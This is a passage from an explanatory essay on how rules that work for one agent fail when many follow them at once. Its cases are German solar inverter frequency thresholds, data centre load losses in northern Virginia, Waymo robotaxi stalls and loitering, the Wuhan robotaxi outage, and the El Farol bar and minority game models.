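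Some older inverters could only switch on or off. For these, engineers could assign different switch-off frequencies to different plants. The 2012 ordinance lists sixteen settings from 50.25 to 51.00 Hz, in steps of 0.05 Hz, and requires an even spread across the affected capacity in each grid operator's area. If plants producing *P* gigawatts used all sixteen settings equally, the output switched off by the time the frequency reached *f* would be about

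*D*(*f*) = *P*(*f* − 50.2)/0.8.

With *P* = 9, only 1.1 GW would disconnect by 50.3 Hz, and 2.25 GW by 50.4 Hz, which is enough to remove a 2 GW surplus. The other twelve groups could then stay connected. VDE wrote that spreading the thresholds this way would have practically the same overall effect as gradual reduction.

The improvement under this scheme comes entirely from inverters switching off at different frequencies. An inverter set to 50.65 Hz switches off just as abruptly as one set to 50.2 Hz, so a single-agent test would show no improvement. Owners couldn't have arranged the different settings alone, so the ordinance gave transmission operators eight weeks to tell local networks which setting each inverter needed.

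Inverters that disconnect at different times could still disturb the grid by reconnecting together, just as cars that start charging at the same cheap hour create a shadow peak. Under the ordinance, an inverter with a staggered threshold must wait at least 30 seconds before it reconnects. Newer plants that have switched off completely wait until the grid has been stable for at least a minute, then raise their output by 10% of capacity per minute.

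Spain had avoided the problem. ENTSO-E reported in 2012 that Spanish renewable plants above 10 MW disconnected at different frequencies, and that smaller ones disconnected only above 51 Hz.

### The retrofit

Germany's ordinance, *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2012), took effect on 26 July 2012. It required local network operators to upgrade plants above 100 kW by August 2013, those above 30 kW by May 2014 and those above 10 kW by the end of 2014. It exempted any plant that would have needed a new inverter. Most of the work was updating software or changing a setting, but a technician usually had to visit the site.

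The 2011 study estimated the cost at €65–175 million, or roughly €200–560 for each of the 315,000 plants. Customers paid through network charges and the renewable energy levy. Owners paid nothing, but could lose their guaranteed price for solar power if they didn't cooperate.

The ordinance allowed less than two and a half years for the upgrades, but the study expected them to take three to four, with installers upgrading 8,500–11,000 of the 400,000 plants a month. In August 2014, pv magazine (2014) reported that installers had finished about half, and blamed the delay on the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved. That December, ENTSO-E expected the German and Italian programmes to finish by the end of 2015, or possibly 2016.

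The German solar industry association, BSW-Solar, says in *Kein erhöhtes Blackout-Risiko bei viel Sonne* (2025) that every solar plant above 10 kW from before 2012 has now had the upgrade. The association represents the industry and was answering press reports about blackout risks, so an official count would be better evidence. It also says that reducing output gradually has helped stabilise the frequency in real disturbances, but doesn't name them.

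Germany couldn't remove the risk alone, because other countries' inverters respond to the same frequency. ENTSO-E calculated that after the German and Italian upgrades, about 8,200 MW of small generators across continental Europe would still disconnect at 50.2 Hz, above the safe limit of about 6,000 MW of installed capacity. It recommended that other countries also upgrade their older plants.

### A projected danger and two real disturbances

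The mass shutdown of solar plants was a projection, but the grid frequency had already exceeded the 50.2 Hz that would trigger it in two disturbances. On 28 September 2003, Italy lost its connection to the continental grid, which left the remaining countries with too much power. On 4 November 2006, the grid split into three parts, one of which had a large surplus. Germany had far less solar capacity then, and Döring's warning was about similar disturbances on a sunny day.

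The 2006 disturbance is the best evidence that the mechanism is real. ENTSO-E reports that wind farms disconnected and reconnected without coordination around 50.2 Hz, which brought some areas close to collapse. It claims that the same event would have ended in a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012. This is a judgement about a hypothetical event, and it assumes that the sun would have been shining.

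The likelihood of such a day is less certain. In 2012, ENTSO-E saw no severe risk in normal operation, partly because large frequency swings usually came in the morning and evening. It also noted that if the frequency rose slowly, small differences in measurement and delay might keep the inverters from all disconnecting at once. However, its 2014 study noted that the frequency had stayed near 50.1 Hz around midday on 4 May 2012 without any fault, and that losing 2 GW of consumption at such a moment could push it past 50.2 Hz.

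ENTSO-E refused to base the decision on a cost-benefit analysis. It compared the safeguard to a building's emergency stairs, which architects include however unlikely a fire is. That argument could justify almost any expense, but it is easier to accept when the repair costs a few hundred euros per plant.

Under a related rule, many wind, biomass and other plants disconnected when the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This rule was harder to defend from the grid's point of view, because a low frequency already means a shortage of power and even the first plant to disconnect makes it worse. Only local safety could justify it. BMWi put the capacity involved at 27 GW. In December 2014, the German cabinet approved extending the ordinance to about 21,000 such plants.

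### Data centres and the July 2024 load loss

Data centres can cause the opposite imbalance, because they consume power instead of producing it. When many of them disconnect, the grid has too much power, and both frequency and voltage rise.

Data centres disconnect from the grid when its voltage drops too far. When lightning or broken equipment causes a short circuit on a power line, the voltage nearby drops until automatic switches isolate the fault, usually within a fraction of a second. Computers can fail during such a dip, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which switch them to batteries or a flywheel, and then to diesel generators if necessary. Switching does a single data centre almost no harm and may spare it large losses.

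On 10 July 2024, electricity demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 MW in northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the entire drop came from data centres, and that their own equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected them.

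The incident began when a device protecting a 230 kV line from lightning failed. Utilities often switch a line back on automatically after a fault, in case the cause has gone. Automatic equipment tried to switch this line back on three times from each end, and because the fault was permanent, customers nearby experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42–66 milliseconds and cut the voltage to 25–40% of normal.

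Many data centres had controls that counted the dips, typically switching to backup power after three within a minute and staying there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and didn't return for hours. Each rule was reasonable by itself, because trying the line again can restore power quickly and repeated dips are a good reason to doubt the grid supply. But trying the line again caused the repeated dips that made the data centres disconnect.

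The grid coped easily. Frequency, which is normally 60 Hz in North America, peaked at 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down. NERC was concerned that planners had prepared for losing large power stations but not for losing so many customers at once.

### The larger event of July 2026

A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on 17 February 2025. According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reposted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, about 70 data centres were involved in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Mike Bryson, a senior manager at the grid operator PJM Interconnection, asked in the report what would happen if the loss were 3,000 or 5,000 MW.

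Four months later, on the morning of 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service, and about 3,800 MW of data centre load disconnected. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) also reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history.

According to preliminary findings published by PJM, the data centres disconnected in two waves. The first, of 2,970 MW, followed the line's failure. This loss of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two waves add up to slightly more than the reported total, perhaps because some load returned in between. The second wave was about 37% as large as the first. This is positive feedback, which may also have deepened the 1987 crash.

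PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, where NERC allows 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. But total demand was almost 100,000 MW at the time. Data centres run around the clock, so the same loss could happen on a mild night, when total demand is lower and the loss would be a larger share of it.

A voltage dip is strongest near the fault, so identical data centres a thousand kilometres apart won't usually disconnect at the same time. What matters is therefore how many are close to one another. The German inverters responded to frequency, which is nearly the same across the continental grid, so what mattered was their total number across the continent.

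### Are the data centres too sensitive, or badly coordinated?

PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said that the data centres were "too sensitive" and should have stayed connected in July 2026, because the grid's protection had cleared the fault normally. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine, the Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia argues that the 2024 event happened because nobody had coordinated the data centres' protection with the utilities', not because any individual setting was wrong. He says that designers chose cautious settings when the industry was too small to affect the grid, and companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus.

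NERC's findings support Savalia's explanation for 2024, when most of the load disconnected only on the third dip. Bernabeu's explanation fits the first wave in 2026 better, although PJM didn't say in its preliminary account whether counting played a part. The remedy depends on which explanation applies. More tolerant equipment would help with a single dip, but a control that counts to three could still disconnect a tolerant data centre if repeated attempts to restart the line cause more dips.

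Under either diagnosis, one data centre has little reason to change. Its advantage *g* from switching to backup doesn't fall when others switch too, and may even rise, because their departure disturbs the voltage further. Savalia argues that the industry as a whole does have a reason to change, since each large event strengthens the political case against data centres and makes it harder for them to sell flexible demand to grid operators. He wants companies to remove counting schemes that keep a site disconnected for hours, and utilities to publish how their lines restart after a fault.

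### New rules for staying connected

Grid operators call the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance "ride-through". PJM had the same problem with wind and solar inverters that disconnected during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Regulators are moving towards binding rules for data centres. NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres in May 2026, and ride-through requirements took effect in Texas on 1 August.

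On 16 July, six days before the large event in Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of 2026. This first set won't include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. Without waiting for those, PJM proposed in September that both new and existing data centres stay connected during normally cleared faults (PJM, 2026). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

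Existing sites will be the hardest part, as they were in Germany. Savalia writes that some need only new settings, while others need changes to software that manufacturers never meant anyone to adjust, or a redesign that takes years. Some sites can't ride through a disturbance at all.

A common minimum would keep data centres connected during ordinary faults. But if every site disconnects at exactly that minimum, they will still all disconnect together when a dip is slightly worse than the rule covers. German engineers dealt with this problem in solar inverters by reducing output gradually or spreading the thresholds. A data centre can't easily run its servers on less voltage, but sites could tolerate different depths and lengths of dip beyond the minimum, and reconnect at different times.

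## Asking a human and waiting in quiet streets: robotaxis

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates them in several US cities. Two of its cars' rules work well for a single car. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it stops and asks a remote employee, which works as long as someone is free to answer. Between trips, it waits near likely riders, sometimes on a quiet residential street, which bothers few people unless other cars keep doing the same.

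### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can cross and waits for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that agents usually reply promptly.

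Some signals had failed by noon, but for several hours the cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to human agents rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections until an agent answered. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

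Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that "a concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. It relied on an assumption about its environment, that an agent would be free. This held for a small fleet, but nobody had revised the assumption as the fleet grew.

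The delays also affected the emergency services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances. The cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one at the substation. At a public hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline for first responders, which delayed the people trying to clear the cars. City dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

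It is unclear how much of the evening's gridlock the robotaxis caused, and nobody has published a measurement that separates their effect from that of the outage. In its blog post, Waymo mainly blames the outage itself and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic at some intersections.

### Did 1,500 robotaxis stall?

SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That figure can't be right, because Waymo reported in its filing that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Jacobs's press report, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, gives a similar figure of more than 800 cars for the whole Bay Area.

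The larger number is a count of stops. In those eleven hours, the 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of almost two per car. City officials at the hearing cited nearly 1,600 "vehicle stoppages", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA therefore seems to have reported stops as cars in its written account. Waymo hasn't published how many different cars stopped.

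The two sides agree more closely on how the stops ended. Waymo says the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of them, which leaves about 63 that needed manual retrieval, the same number the city gives.

Even with the lower count of cars, the disruption was large. The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, which adds up to more than 53 hours of standing cars. But Waymo says the count includes cars that were waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, as well as those stopped at dark signals.

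### A backlog in an invented fleet

A rule that worked for years can fail within an hour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each car sends a request after an average of 50 minutes of driving during an outage, and five operators can together clear ten requests a minute. Fifty cars send one request a minute, so an operator is almost always free. A thousand cars send twenty a minute, so the backlog begins to grow by ten a minute.

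It doesn't grow at that rate forever, because a car that is waiting for a reply sends no new requests. If *W* of the 1,000 cars are waiting, the backlog grows each minute by

(1,000 − *W*)/50 − 10 = 10 − *W*/50.

About 90 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 350 after an hour. The number stops growing at *W* = 500, when half the fleet is standing still and each car waits 50 minutes for a reply that takes an operator 30 seconds.

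| Cars in the fleet | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting in the end | Cars driving in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | Fewer than one on average | About 50 |
| 400 | 8 | A few | Almost 400 |
| 1,000 | 20 | About 500 | About 500 |
| 2,000 | 40 | About 1,500 | About 500 |

The operators can keep about 500 cars moving, however many the company owns. Beyond that number, each additional car adds one more to the queue. The break-even point here is a fleet size instead of a share of traffic, and the wait hardly grows before the fleet reaches it. A company that expanded gradually from 50 cars to 400 might therefore see no sign of trouble in its records of earlier outages. This may also be why San Francisco had several quiet hours before the jam, although Waymo hasn't explained what made requests surge at 5 p.m.

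Stalled cars can also cause more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures of the outage that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Suppose blocked streets make the remaining cars in the invented fleet send a request after every 25 minutes of driving instead of 50. The operators can then keep only 250 cars moving, and the other 750 wait.

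The order of replies therefore matters. An operator who helps the car at the front of a jam may free several cars behind it, while one who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move anyway. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that the industry often lacks good systems for sorting requests when they exceed capacity, and that such a jam is hard to untangle for a company that treats each car as independent and not as part of a larger system.

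### Why staffing for an ordinary day fails

On an ordinary day, one car might request help with a badly parked lorry and another with roadworks several kilometres away. These requests are roughly independent, so they rarely arrive all at once. If each of the 1,000 cars sends one every 500 minutes, the operators receive an average of two a minute, and the chance of more than ten in a given minute is less than 1 in 100,000. Five operators, who together can handle five times the average load, would seem like plenty.

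When cars ask for help independently of one another, a larger fleet needs less spare operator capacity per car, because the typical variation in requests grows only with the square root of their number. A fleet of 1,000 cars might send two requests a minute, give or take 1.4, while a fleet of 100,000 would send 200, give or take 14. A manager who looked only at ordinary days could reasonably reduce the number of operators per car as the fleet grew.

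An outage removes this benefit because every car has the same problem. In the example, each car's request rate rises tenfold at the same moment, and averaging across the fleet doesn't reduce that rise. Neighbourhood transformers have the same weakness when all the cars on a street start charging as the cheap electricity rate begins.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, thinks the government should require backup staff for such events, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the invented fleet, ten operators could just keep up with 1,000 cars in an outage, but they would have little to do on other days. The alternative is for the cars to make fewer requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the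 Chronicle that the cars could have resolved the jams themselves if Waymo had let them cross without the extra check.

The choice between these remedies depends on how much safety the check adds, and there is little public evidence about that. Remote agents can catch a car's mistakes, but they also make their own. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One such case doesn't show that the checks do more harm than good. Removing them is also risky, because all the cars run similar software and could repeat the same misjudgement across the fleet.

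### Other explanations and missing figures

Early reports suggested a different cause. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) discussed the danger of robotaxis losing contact with remote agents. More agents wouldn't have helped cars that couldn't reach them. Smith also considered this possibility, and a third, that the agents had replied but the cars' software had rejected their advice.

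Waymo says a surge of requests was followed by slow replies, which supports the queue explanation. The company repeated this account to regulators and at the hearing, but it doesn't rule out that some cars also lost their connection. The account comes only from Waymo, and the figures needed to test it are missing.

One of those figures is the number of agents on duty that day. Supervisors, the members of the city's legislature, asked at the hearing for the ratio of remote operators to cars, and SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give it. But a company-wide ratio was already public. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. It doesn't say how many were available to San Francisco in December.

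That ratio means little without the number of requests and the time each one takes. If agents needed 30 seconds per request, as in the invented example, 70 of them could handle 140 a minute. They would fall behind only if each of the 829 cars in the outage area sent a request more than about once every six minutes. Since a backlog did form, either the cars sent requests very often, the replies took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents were available.

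No company has published how often its cars ask for human help. Senator Markey's office asked seven developers of automated vehicles, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic or when it would add enough capacity to reply faster.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

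Waymo told the state regulator that it now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and that it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there have more context and ask less often. Both changes use information that a single car doesn't have. A car at one dark signal can't tell whether a bulb has failed or the whole district has lost power, but the company can by comparing reports from many cars.

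In the invented fleet, the second change would help more than adding a few operators. If the cars asked after every 200 minutes of driving instead of every 50, then 1,000 cars would send five requests a minute, which the original five operators could manage easily. More than 2,000 cars would still overwhelm them.

Later incidents in San Francisco didn't test these changes directly. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry based on press reports. A single car can usually leave a crowded event and recharge elsewhere, but dozens in the same jam couldn't. Human drivers were stuck too, and it isn't clear from the entry how much the robotaxis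 added to the jam.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded some streets, and robotaxis again blocked intersections. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* puts the pause at about 11 a.m. and adds that Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. This fleet-level response came earlier in the event than in December, when the service ran for almost six hours after the first signals failed. But a storm can be forecast, unlike a substation fire, so the comparison makes the newer procedure look better than it is.

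The flood also shows the risk of making cars less cautious. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. A fleet that stops at every large puddle can block a city, but letting the cars drive on risks repeating a dangerous mistake wherever it rains.

### The Wuhan outage

The largest comparable event in China happened on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Express Tribune, 2026) attributes that number to a traffic police officer. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan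 exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

The police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure", which doesn't explain much. If all the cars depended on a central computer and it failed, the number of cars didn't cause the fault. Wuhan's failure would then be different in kind from San Francisco's, where everything worked as designed but there were more requests than the staff could handle. The number of cars still determined the damage in both cities. Stopping is a sensible precaution for one confused car, because other traffic can usually get round it, but a hundred stopped cars can close roads.

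Chinese regulators treated the outage as a problem for the whole industry. They suspended new licences for cars that can drive without human supervision under set conditions, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars were not involved in the outage.

### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

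The rule for waiting between trips has caused less serious trouble, mostly for residents. Waymo says its cars choose where to park based on local regulations, the positions of its other cars and proximity to areas of high demand, according to Slashdot's *Why Do Waymos Keep Loitering in Front of My House?*, which summarises a report in The Verge. A quiet street near a busy district can meet all three conditions.

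In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV, a local station, that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. When a resident put a child-safety sign in the road, eight cars at one point got stuck trying to turn round.

Fifty passes don't necessarily mean fifty cars, since the same ones may have circled. WSB-TV's reporter saw only one car, around mid-morning, with someone in the driver's seat. But FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes videos that show more than a dozen cars, which supports part of the residents' account.

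Waymo told the station that its cars wait in certain busy areas to reach riders quickly, and that it had worked with its "fleet partner" to correct the routing. It didn't say what had sent the cars to Battleview Drive or how many were involved, so the cause may have been a mapping or routing error that had little to do with the rule for waiting. Even so, one car making the same mistake once a day would probably have attracted no attention.

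### Parked cars in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles case fits the rule better, because the cars there were waiting for riders. Chuck Hudson, who lives in Westchester, near the city's main airport, said Waymo cars had begun parking outside his house in May, sometimes at 1 or 2 a.m. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026), he estimated they appeared six to twelve times a day. His security camera recorded several competing for the same space. Another resident said the cars made it harder to park on streets that airport travellers already used, but a third wasn't bothered, because they usually left soon.

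Waymo confirmed the practice but gave no numbers. It said parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gives riders faster service, and that studies show it reduces the distance cars drive empty. City councilmember Traci Park said the parking broke city rules and that Waymo had agreed to stop it in Westchester. FOX 11 Los Angeles' later report, *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic*, also mentions nearby Ladera Heights, but we can't tell whether the cars had moved there from Westchester.

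Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the repeated visits to machine-learning systems that pick the best spot without variation. A rule that takes account of other Waymo cars doesn't necessarily prevent this. It can stop two cars from waiting together, but when the first one leaves, the same space becomes the best choice for the next. If twelve cars a day each wait there for 20 minutes, one after another, they occupy the space for four hours.

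Even as these visits add up, the rule stays almost as useful to Waymo, because the company pays nothing for the space and the next rider is just as close. As with the cheap charging hour, the burden falls on other people, so it wouldn't show up in journey times or pick-up times.

### Driving around to avoid parking fees

Keeping robotaxis off residential streets could make traffic worse if they drive around instead. Adam Millard-Ball examined this problem in his 2019 paper *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem*, mainly for privately owned cars. An automated car can drop off its owner and then look for free parking further away, return home, or drive around slowly until the owner needs it. Using a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco, he estimated that automated cars could more than double driving to, from and within dense city centres. Some of the increase would come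 from cars driving around slowly or travelling to distant parking spaces, and some from new trips by people whom parking fees had deterred.

Congestion makes cruising cheaper. Suppose driving costs $0.20 a kilometre and parking costs $4 an hour. An hour of cruising costs $6 at 30 km/h but only $1 at 5 km/h, so the car should park when traffic moves faster than 20 km/h and keep driving when it is slower. These invented figures leave out costs that depend on time, such as the electricity for the car's computers, but in Millard-Ball's analysis, too, cruising gets cheaper as traffic slows.

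The advantage *g* therefore rises with the number of cruising cars, because each one slows the traffic and makes cruising cheaper for the others. Schelling's example of daylight saving time has the same form, except that each new adopter helps the rest, whereas each cruising car delays everyone else on the road. In a single-agent test at 30 km/h, cruising would cost $2 an hour more than parking, so an engineer might conclude that no car would ever do it. But when enough cars cruise to slow the traffic to 5 km/h, cruising costs $3 an hour less than parking.

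Millard-Ball concluded that cities should charge vehicles for the time they occupy the street, whether parked or moving, and add a separate charge for distance. A car then couldn't avoid paying for its space by driving slowly. The time charge would also apply to robotaxis that wait for free on residential streets.

### What a single operator can coordinate

A single company controlled each of these robotaxi fleets, unlike the drivers who follow competing navigation apps or the funds that sold in August 2007. Without needing a rival's consent, Waymo could have told some of its cars to avoid the dark district, limited the number there to what its agents could support, or stopped the service at 5 p.m. instead of 5:55. It also had a reason to act, since stranded cars earn nothing and the jam damaged its reputation. It seems to have lacked a warning that requests were about to exceed capacity,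 which the alert it added afterwards is meant to provide.

Control of the whole fleet helps less when the harm falls on other people. Waymo was already spacing out its cars in Los Angeles, but it described a system based on regulations, demand and other Waymo cars, not on how often the same household had one outside. The company stopped using Hudson's block only after he complained to it and to his councilmember.

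Coordination could even do harm when cars cruise instead of parking. One car can't slow a city's traffic enough to make cruising cheaper than parking, but an operator with thousands of cars could, and Millard-Ball's analysis suggests that this would save it money. No report from San Francisco, Atlanta or Los Angeles suggests that Waymo has tried this, and the company says it parks its cars partly to avoid adding to congestion.

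## Avoiding the crowd: the El Farol problem and minority games

A robotaxi company can send its cars to different streets, but agents with no common operator have to guess where the others will go. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, 100 people who can't consult each other decide whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come.

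### Why a shared forecast refutes itself

Suppose all 100 people use the same forecast. If the forecast is below 60, they all go and the bar is packed. If it is 60 or more, they all stay home and the bar is empty. No shared forecast can be right, so more data or a better forecasting method wouldn't help.

The contradiction disappears if forecasts differ. When 59 people expect a quiet night and 41 expect a crowd, the 59 go and have a good evening. The other 41 wrongly stay home, and their absence keeps the bar quiet. The contradiction also disappears if people choose at random, because a shared forecast such as "there is an even chance of a crowd" can then be true.

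Arthur simulated 100 people whose forecasts differed. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful. Each week, everyone followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing.

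This balance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use kept predicting a crowd, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then look accurate, more people would follow them, and attendance would rise.

The result depends on people using different rules. Arthur noted that if every available rule could only forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would always go. He left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. In his model, they would all find the same rule most accurate, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week. Machines in a fleet are in the same position if they all run the same software on the same data.

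### Choosing at random

Random choice can work even if all 100 people follow the same rule. Suppose a quiet evening is worth 1, a crowded one −1 and staying at home 0, and each person goes with probability *p*. Going is worth exactly as much as staying at home if

P(at most 58 of the other 99 go) = 1/2,

which gives a *p* of about 0.59. Nobody can then gain by behaving differently. Attendance averages 59, with a standard deviation of √(100*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 4.9, so it is usually between 54 and 64.

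People who randomise for their own benefit can still lose most of the benefit they could get from the bar. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives language-model agents a version of the problem in which an agent earns 10 at an uncrowded bar, −2 at a crowded one and 1 at home. The bar is crowded when at least 70% attend. Going and staying at home earn the same on average if the chance of an uncrowded bar is a quarter, because 10 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 1. At that equilibrium, agents who go find a crowd three times out of four, and everyone averages 1, the same as if they had all stayed at home.

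An operator could instead program 100 agents to go to the bar with a probability of 0.6. The bar would be crowded in about one round in 40, and the agents' average payoff would be about 6.2. But any single agent could then get a higher payoff by always going, so the operator would need control of the whole fleet.

Randomising also relies on the choices being independent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* derives the variance of attendance when each pair of *N* agents' choices has a correlation ρ:

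*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

For Arthur's 100 people, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 4.9 to about 16.

### The minority game

The physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win.

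All the players know which side won each of the last *m* rounds. There are 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible histories, and a strategy assigns a side to each one. With a memory of two rounds, the histories are AA, AB, BA and BB, and one strategy might be to choose B, A, A and B respectively. Each player receives a few strategies at random, keeps track of how often each would have won, and plays the most successful one.

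Coin-tossing is the benchmark. If 101 players choose sides by tossing coins, the number on side A has a standard deviation of about 5, and 46 or 47 players win in an average round. Smaller swings mean more winners, since a split of 70 to 31 leaves only 31.

Whether the players beat coin-tossing depends mainly on the ratio of possible histories to players. The table shows this for 101 players with two strategies each. Many strategies give nearly the same answers, so the number of clearly different ones is only about 2<sup>*m*+1</sup>.

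| Memory (rounds) | Possible histories | Histories per player | Copies of each clearly different strategy | Swings compared with coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | About 25 | Larger |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 | 1 or 2 | Smaller |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 | Almost none | About the same |

With a short memory, many players hold the same strategy. When A wins after a particular history, every strategy that picks A after that history gains a point, so more players follow those strategies the next time it occurs. They crowd onto A, and B wins. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* calls this a "maladaptive phase", in which the record of past winners doesn't help the strategies predict the next one. The players do worse than players who toss coins because they all respond to that record anyway.

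With a medium memory, a group that follows one strategy often faces a group of similar size following the opposite one, and their choices cancel out. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* finds that players who remember *m* rounds do better than random choice when 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> is roughly the number of players times the number of strategies each one holds. For 101 players with two strategies each, *m* is six or seven. With a very long memory, players rarely share a strategy, so their choices are almost as unrelated as coin tosses.

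A rule that works in a small population can therefore fail in a large one. A group of 101 players who remember six rounds does better than coin-tossing. With about 1,600 such players, the number of histories per player falls to 0.04, the same as in the first row of the table.

### How people choose between two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested how people handle a similar problem. In each of twelve sessions, 18 people, mostly law and economics students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With *n*<sub>M</sub> people on the main road and *n*<sub>S</sub> on the side road, the travel times were

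*t*<sub>M</sub> = 6 + 2*n*<sub>M</sub> and *t*<sub>S</sub> = 12 + 3*n*<sub>S</sub>.

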